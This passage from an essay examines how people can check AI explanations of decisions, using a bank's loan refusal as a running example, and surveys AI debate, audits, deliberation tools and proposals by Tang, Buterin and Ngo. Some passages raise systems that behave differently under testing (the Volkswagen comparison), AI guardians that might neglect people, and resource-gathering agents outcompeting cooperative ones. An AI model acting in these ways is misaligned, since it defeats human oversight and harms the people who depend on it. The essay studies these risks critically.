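This is more serious when the explainer does more of the thinking. *How Much Can AI Understand?* (Cho, Zachry and McDonald, 2026) examines how experienced Wikipedia editors make sense of long discussions. An AI tool can condense a discussion lightly or pick out only the points it rates as important. The more selective it is, the less work the reader has to do, but the more she has to trust its choices. Cho et al. propose that people make the final interpretation and that the tool link its summaries to the original text. An explainer that identified the shopkeeper's premium as the cause could likewise show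 her the message in which the premium went up.

Independent explainers could also compete. In an experiment by Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024), people answered questions about a story they hadn't read. Two AI models argued for different answers, and a program marked which of their quotations came from the story. People chose the right answer 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent without help. They could rely on the verified quotations, and each model could help its case by pointing out the other's mistakes. The shopkeeper might benefit in a similar way if the bank supplied one explainer and a consumer organisation supplied another.

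Competition helps much less when the explainers make the same mistakes, as different companies' models often do. Suppose each explainer is wrong about one refusal in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong about one refusal in 100. If the second repeats half of the first one's errors, they will agree on a wrong explanation for one refusal in 20, and customers will have no warning. Even two otherwise very different explainers would have this problem if both relied on the insurer's flood map.

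The shopkeeper could instead ask for predictions she can check. If an explainer predicts the highest premium the bank would have accepted, and the bank has to let her resubmit her application with altered figures, she can try premiums just above and below it. An explainer that guessed yes or no at random would get ten such predictions all right about once in 1,000 attempts. She doesn't need to understand the explainer to test it, just as a patient can judge a painkiller without knowing any chemistry.

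But she can check predictions only for the cases she tries, and the bank might treat test cases differently. Volkswagen programmed millions of diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Some predictions also take too long to check. If the insurer's model predicts one flood in 80 years, she won't live long enough to find out whether it was right.

Human experts could therefore inspect a random sample of explanations. If 2 per cent of all explanations are wrong, a sample of 150 has about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, whether the bank issues 10,000 explanations a year or 10 million. But random samples are bad at finding local mistakes. If the only wrong explanations among 10,000 are those for twelve shops on one hill, the same sample has about a one in six chance of including any of them. Experts would find such mistakes sooner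 if they also used customers' complaints to choose which cases to inspect.

The EU has made some progress towards this. Amendments to the AI Act, published on EUR-Lex, let the EU's AI Office order companies to give it access to their AI systems and explain them. The Office can appoint independent experts and auditors to help. These powers mainly cover systems built on a company's own general-purpose model and systems that form part of very large online platforms. They largely exclude banks' own systems, which financial regulators oversee.

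In the loan example, the shopkeeper could resubmit her application to confirm that the premium had decided the outcome. A rival explainer might point out that the insurer had changed its map. Once she saw that the map ignored the hill, she could recognise the mistake without AI. An explanation stops being circular when it leads to a claim that a person can check herself. The shopkeeper might still need a surveyor to convince the insurer, and a borrower whose refusal depended on something less visible would have to rely much more on experts.

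### Comparing notes

An explanation of one refusal doesn't show the shopkeeper that eleven neighbours had the same problem. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, had a similar difficulty because the site gave them no way to compare experiences of the people who hired them. Murray-Rust and colleagues recount that researchers created Turkopticon, which let workers share information about bad employers and act together. It needed no access to Amazon's software because the workers already had the information, though each had only a small part of it.

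Polis, a program for finding points of agreement in large groups, can help with disputes as well as shared complaints. People write short statements and vote on each other's, but they can't reply, so they have less chance to quarrel. The program groups people who vote alike and shows which statements have support in every group. In 2015, a Taiwanese project called vTaiwan used Polis to discuss how to regulate Uber. Uber's supporters and opponents formed separate groups at first, but both came to support statements on matters such as insurance and fair rules for drivers, and the government's later regulations reflected some of these. By 2018, the project had dealt with 26 issues, and its organisers said that about 80 per cent had led to government action. But the government was not obliged to act on the results, and the project later lost momentum.

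The Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind researchers described in *Science* in 2024, takes a larger part in the discussion. Members of a small group write down their opinions, and a language model drafts several statements for the group. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and the system selects one with broad support, then revises it after the members criticise it. In trials with 5,734 people in Britain, participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, though the mediators weren't professionals. Their views also tended to move closer together.

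The trials tested whether people agreed, not whether they understood the issue, and the machine didn't check facts. A group of shopkeepers could endorse a well-written statement that blamed the bank for the insurer's mistake. Cho and colleagues also warn that AI summaries may leave out minority opinions and make a group look more united than it is. Polis carries less of this risk because people vote on sentences that other people wrote.

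More recent projects combine the two approaches. In early 2025, nearly 8,000 residents of Bowling Green, Kentucky, used Polis to discuss the future of their area, and the organisers used Google's AI models to sort and summarise what they wrote. Few officials would have had time to read all of it. A resident who reads only the summary learns a good deal about her neighbours' opinions, but she depends on the AI system to select the ones that matter.

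### One application in twenty

None of these tools replaces having done some of the work. Pilots, who have worked with automation for decades, are a useful comparison. Stephen Casner and colleagues (2014) asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots, even those who rarely practised, could still control the aircraft by hand. They had much more trouble keeping track of their position without the map display, working out what to do next and recognising that an instrument had failed. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse.

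This is a small study of one profession, but it suggests that keeping a person present isn't enough. A loan officer who clicks "approve" all day is like a pilot whose mind has wandered from the flight. To stay in practice, she would have to decide some applications herself before seeing the agent's recommendation.

This need not be expensive. If officers decided one application in 20 instead of reading them all, the cost in the earlier example would fall from 400,000 to 20,000, or about 1 per cent of what the bank makes on loans. The bank might recover some of that cost, because the officers would be more likely to notice the agent's mistakes.

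The customers would benefit much less. If the shopkeeper's daughter applies for six loans during her career and the bank picks cases at random, she has only about a one in four chance of dealing with an officer. Judging by the experiment with programmers, she would probably learn more by preparing her own application and then comparing it with the one her bookkeeping program produces. That would take her an evening or two, and since nobody can make her do it, she probably won't in a busy year.

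### A spirit for every village

These remedies depend on institutions staying understandable and people making some effort. If AI systems become far more capable than people, both may be too much to expect. Audrey Tang, Vitalik Buterin and Richard Ngo have each suggested how people might live alongside such systems without understanding everything they do.

Tang, Taiwan's first digital minister, wants many AI systems that each look after one community and have no goals beyond it. Tang calls them *kami*, after the local spirits of Japanese religion. A *kami* for the shopkeeper's district might help residents settle disputes and deal with insurers. It would act as a facilitator for the whole community rather than work for any one person. Residents could understand much about it because they would see its effects every day and help guide it. They would know less about how thousands of *kami*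 interacted, and the important decisions might be made in those interactions.

*Prosocial Media* (Weyl, Thorburn and colleagues, 2025), which Tang co-wrote, makes a related proposal to label each social media post with the communities that broadly accept it and those that it divides. A reader could then tell whether a popular claim about her town had support throughout the town or only in one part of it. This would improve her coarse model of what other people think. Communities and individuals would pay much of the cost through subscriptions. The paper sets out a design, so it can't show whether readers would understand each other better.

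Competition is the main threat to Tang's plan. An AI system that can pursue any profitable opportunity anywhere will probably earn more than one that serves a single village. Tang answers that rules can change what is profitable. Before good substitutes were widely available, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the deadline pushed companies to develop alternatives. But those chemicals were a small part of the economy. Countries that expect AI to determine their wealth and military strength would find it much harder to agree on limits, and even harder to detect cheating.

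Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism* that people should speed up technologies that favour defence over attack and don't concentrate power. He calls this approach d/acc. One of his examples is Community Notes, which adds a correction to a post on X only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Another is cryptography. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. A bank could use one to prove, without disclosing its rule, that it had judged the shopkeeper by the same rule as everybody else.

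Such a proof would protect her from one kind of cheating by showing that the bank had been consistent, but she still wouldn't know why it refused her or that the flood map was wrong. Buterin's approach therefore preserves more security than understanding. It may survive competition better than Tang's, because a defence can work against an opponent nobody understands. But proofs about large AI models take much more computing than running the models does, and companies tend to spend too little on defences that also benefit everyone else. Buterin also thinks that people may eventually have to merge with AI to keep up, so for him staying separate may be only temporary.

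Ngo, an AI researcher, expects the greatest inequality. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *David Duvenaud reflects on post-AGI workshop* summarises his argument that future beings may differ enormously in intelligence and power, and that people should aim for "healthy asymmetric" relationships, such as those between parents and children. A six-year-old doesn't understand her parents' mortgage, but she can be safe and happy, and can learn a little more each year if they answer her questions.

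In this arrangement, people would still understand daily life but lose most of their grasp of the institutions around them. The stronger party would have to provide for the weaker one and explain things to it. The comparison with parents and children is weakest when it comes to growing up. Parents usually expect their daughter to understand a mortgage one day and to manage without them, whereas people might never catch up with AI. If people couldn't expect to catch up, AI would look more like Krook's permanent guardian than a parent.

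At the same workshop, Joe Carlsmith asked whether cooperative agents can survive against rivals that put everything into copying themselves and gathering resources. Parental care has survived such competition in nature because raising children is how parents reproduce. An AI system would get no such advantage from caring for people, and would have fewer resources for competing than a system that didn't care for them. Teachers, neighbours and courts can also step in when parents neglect their children. People who depended on an AI guardian would need someone as powerful as the guardian to step in if it neglected them.
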